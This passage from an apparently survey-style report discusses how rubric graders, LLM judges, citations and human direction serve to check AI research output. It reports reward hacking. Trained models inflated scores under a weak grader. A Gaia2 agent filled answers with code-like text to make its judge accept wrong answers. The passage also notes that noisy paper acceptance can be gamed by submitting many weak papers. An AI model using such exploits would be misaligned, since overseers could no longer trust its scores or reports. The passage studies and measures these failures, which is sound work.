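| Revises the documentation using feedback from models that use the tools | Tries the tools in varied ways |
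| Corrects errors, gaps and inconsistencies | Decides when to stop revising by comparing successive versions |
| Scales to many tools at reasonable cost | Handles complicated inputs and sources of error |
| Keeps up as the tools change | Works with different language models |

The grader was a copy of the model from before training. It received the rubric and a summary of the paper's own solution, while the generator received only the goal. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, which ruled out faults such as being vague or wasteful. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. With ten requirements, a plan within the limit that met seven earned 0.7, and an overlong plan that met nine earned −0.1. GRPO used these rewards in the same way as test results.

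Some items in the right-hand column describe how the original researchers solved the problem. A plan that solved it without trial and error would lose credit, which is a form of false rejection. Even so, experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

Goel and colleagues also asked 25 experts to compare a model's plans from before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They found its plans sounder but less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, which matters because expert scores for untested ideas predicted the results poorly in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang.

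The grader became less useful after about 120 training steps, when its scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained superfluous detail that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100, but they point out that the developer of a frontier model would have no stronger model for this check and would need human experts. Even a jury of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.297, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two verdicts were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 65% of cases.

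### Weak and strong graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a grader's errors change during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies also graded the answers using the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

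Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the requirements the model had newly gained credit for and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% for both |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
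| HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at 0.316 |

Measurements like this could settle how the gap between passing a check and doing the work changes under optimisation. The gap widened with the weak grader and stayed roughly constant with the strong one. The number of rejected credits probably understates the problem, because an item counted only if all three panel members rejected it.

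Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. For example, an answer that only recommended rest might get full credit when the requirement was to recommend rest and explain when to see a doctor. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one.

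A better grader can't correct a bad rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

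The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to what an answer should contain and only 8.6% to correctness and what it should avoid. Training raised the share of requirements met in the first group from 27.6% to 42.5% but lowered it in the second from 51.6% to 49.6%. Changing the weights afterwards would not have exposed this decline, because the total score would have fallen only if the second group had almost 90% of the weight. The rubrics needed more items that could detect the new faults, but listing all the ways an answer could mislead is harder than listing the facts it should include.

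Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning from the rubric. In all four runs, this point came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The method can show when to stop training, but presumably not whether the rubric is good.

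The study's main weaknesses are that each configuration had only one training run and that the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same things the graders miss.

### Using a judge only where it is needed

In many tasks, a program can check some parts but others need judgement. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, such as rescheduling a meeting after a friend replies. A program checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and whether the agent acted in a permissible order and at the right time. A language model judges only flexible content, such as the wording of a message.

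On 450 human-labelled runs, this combination was correct on 99% of the runs it accepted. A language model that judged whole runs by itself was correct on only 53%.

The remaining judge could still be exploited. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated text that looked like code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. This happened on search tasks, where the exact checks offered little protection because the final answer was the only action to check. Adding a general check on the style of the answer stopped the exploit in later experiments. As with other verifiers, this fix addressed an exploit the developers had already noticed.

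### Splitting a question into checkable parts

Researchers can also break up a fuzzy question and check the pieces that allow it.

| Part | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The same procedure gives a similar result again | Whether the procedure answers the question |
| Forecast | A prediction matched a later experiment | Whether the experiment was worth running |
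| Formalisation | A conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions | Whether these describe the intended problem |
| Claim tied to data | The cited code or source supports a statement | Whether the statement matters, or an important one is missing |

Forecasts turn a vague claim of understanding into one that can be tested, and they can help researchers decide which experiments to run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested forecasts on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, which averaged about 66 processor-hours each. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. In searches with a fixed number of experiments, this knowledge increased the best gain by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%.

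Training can improve a model's forecasting accuracy partly by teaching it the answer format. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, training raised a model's accuracy at picking the better of two ideas from 20% to 77%. The starting score was well below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to give a usable answer.

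Changing the question's format is similar to formalisation but less strict. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended training examples into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. But choosing the best of several given answers is easier than writing one, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Someone also has to decide which option is best.

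Checking the parts separately can give too much confidence in the whole. If a paper makes 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 36%. The claims also have to support the conclusion. In the evaluation of Kosmos, the statements that combined data with the literature were the least reliable. The same difficulty led Bowkis and colleagues to expect that errors in safety assessments would go undetected.

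### Working code, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

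The agents did the engineering, which included fixing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce every result. People repaired one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

A replication check would have missed both agents' main faults. One agent tried a few ways to detect when a model's data had changed, found that they didn't work, and concluded that the model's internals contained no useful signal. The experiments could be repeated exactly, but they didn't support such a broad conclusion. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

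The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults the human experts later raised. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its individual criticisms were correct, but it listed the fatal ones alongside many minor ones without distinguishing them, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might provide a useful training signal, but they acknowledge that one that rejected everything would have produced the same record. Running the reviewer on the original authors' papers would be a simple first test.

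Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or its software was to blame. The results are good evidence that working experiments don't guarantee good research, but weak evidence about how often agents fail.

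### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also improved a model's open-ended work, developers might not need a way to check that work. *Where and What to Reward?* tested this by training the same base model on different kinds of prompts and rewards, with 5,000 prompts in each run. The chat columns show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of another model.

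| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half of each, with a verifier for mathematics | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% | 76.3% |

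Training on mathematics with the verifier also improved chat, by 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects and with checked answers, still fell short of chat training, reaching only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

Skill carried over at least as well in the other direction. Training on chat, with no correct answers supplied, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training with the verifier. Training with the verifier had its largest leads on MBPP, a second programming test (61.1% to 56.4%), and on the hardest competition problems (14.3% to 11.7%).

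The chat comparison favours the reward model because both it and the judge score answers by general preference. The base model also had little training in conversation, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to respond in a suitable form. Writing a single chat reply is also very different from carrying out a research project.

Skill can fail to transfer even between closely related tasks. The code-checking model trained by Venkatkrishna and colleagues lost only about 4 points of accuracy when stronger models had written the programs, but about 21 points when the wrong programs were nearly right. Transfer between research fields looks more promising. In the study by Goel and colleagues, training a model on medical research plans raised its rubric scores for machine-learning plans by 15%, but the model learned from rubrics, and other language models scored its plans.

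None of this measures whether training on checkable tasks improves research judgement. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were good at engineering but had poor judgement, which suggests that the two skills can develop separately. The study doesn't test transfer, though, because those models had been through many kinds of training.

### Citations and acceptance as rewards

Other scientists' reactions provide a signal that doesn't depend on a single reviewer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as this signal. It pairs papers from the same field and year, one cited much more than the other, and trains a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The judge's scores are then the reward for training a model to generate research ideas.

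Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper. They also depend on how fashionable the topic is and how well known the authors are, and researchers may cite a paper to criticise it. Pairing papers by field and year removes only some of these influences. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a reviewing model with rewards based on citations, acknowledges that citations are a noisy proxy for scientific value.

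Citations also arrive slowly. A paper may need several years to collect enough of them for a fair comparison, whereas a protein experiment takes less than a day. Training on old papers avoids the wait, but the reward for a new idea is then a prediction of its citations. A generator trained on that prediction could learn to write appealing abstracts, much as other generators have learned to exploit reward models.

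Acceptance by a journal or conference usually takes months rather than years. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains models on records of which tier of journal published each work. According to the paper, individual reviewers agree on quality barely more often than chance. The full record combines many reviewers' judgments, so it may be more reliable than any one of them. Training directly on these outcomes worked better than using reinforcement learning to make the model reason first, which is the opposite of the usual result on tasks with checkable answers.

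For a single paper, acceptance is a very noisy reward. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of submissions. Each committee then accepts about 12.5% of submissions that the other rejects, which is half of the papers it accepts.

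A developer can also exploit this noise without improving the research. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 such papers gives an 88% chance that at least one gets in. Readers would learn little from an announcement of that one success unless the developer also reported the other 19 submissions.

### People as designers of the check

People can also use their judgement before the work starts, by deciding what to measure and how, so that they don't have to rate every output. Li and colleagues, whose test of cheating monitors appeared in the previous section, studied this in October 2026 with AutoBenchmark, in which an agent builds a benchmark for other research agents.

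The agent writes ten tasks with reference solutions and grading criteria. Other models attempt the tasks, a language model reviews the benchmark's quality, and the agent revises the benchmark over ten rounds. The aim is a benchmark that is hard but fair, so lower scores from the models attempting it are better as long as the tasks are sound.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave at the start. In some runs the person wrote one sentence about what to measure, while in others they wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. Rebuttal Bench is about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections, and Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research directions that have already failed. The table shows the scores of two models that were not used to build the benchmarks.

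| Benchmark and human direction | Nemotron's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction roughly halved Nemotron's score on Rebuttal Bench, while a single sentence of direction barely changed it. The smaller gaps are less certain because each score averages only ten tasks. If task scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two benchmarks' average scores would have a standard error of about 13. The 42-point drop on Rebuttal Bench would then be more than three standard errors, but the 6-point drop for Claude Opus 5 on Graveyard Bench could easily be due to chance.

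The detailed direction also included both instructions and selected sources, so the experiment can't show which helped. The comparison with no direction is even weaker, because it uses only one run, and the agent chose a different subject in that run.

Scores alone could not have guided the agent, because impossible tasks and hard tasks both produce low scores. In one round, Rebuttal Bench reached its lowest score so far, 47.4, but the reviewing model rejected that version as infeasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with a benchmark that passed review. The reviewer also found leaked answers in the task files and a supposed textbook chapter that was a copy of a university's home page. However, the reviewer was the same model as the agent that built the benchmarks, so both may have missed the same problems.

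A separate experiment tested human advice given partway through a run. An agent was building SilentTrain Bench, a set of faulty training programs that run without an error message but perform worse than they should. After five rounds the tasks were still too easy, so Li and colleagues split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to use jobs that take several hours, to include complete source files, and to test how the repaired program behaves. Nemotron scored 48.8 on that version and 83.8 on the one built without advice. Both branches had the same subject, sources and first five rounds, so this comparison isolates the effect of the advice better than the others, although it rests on a single pair of runs.
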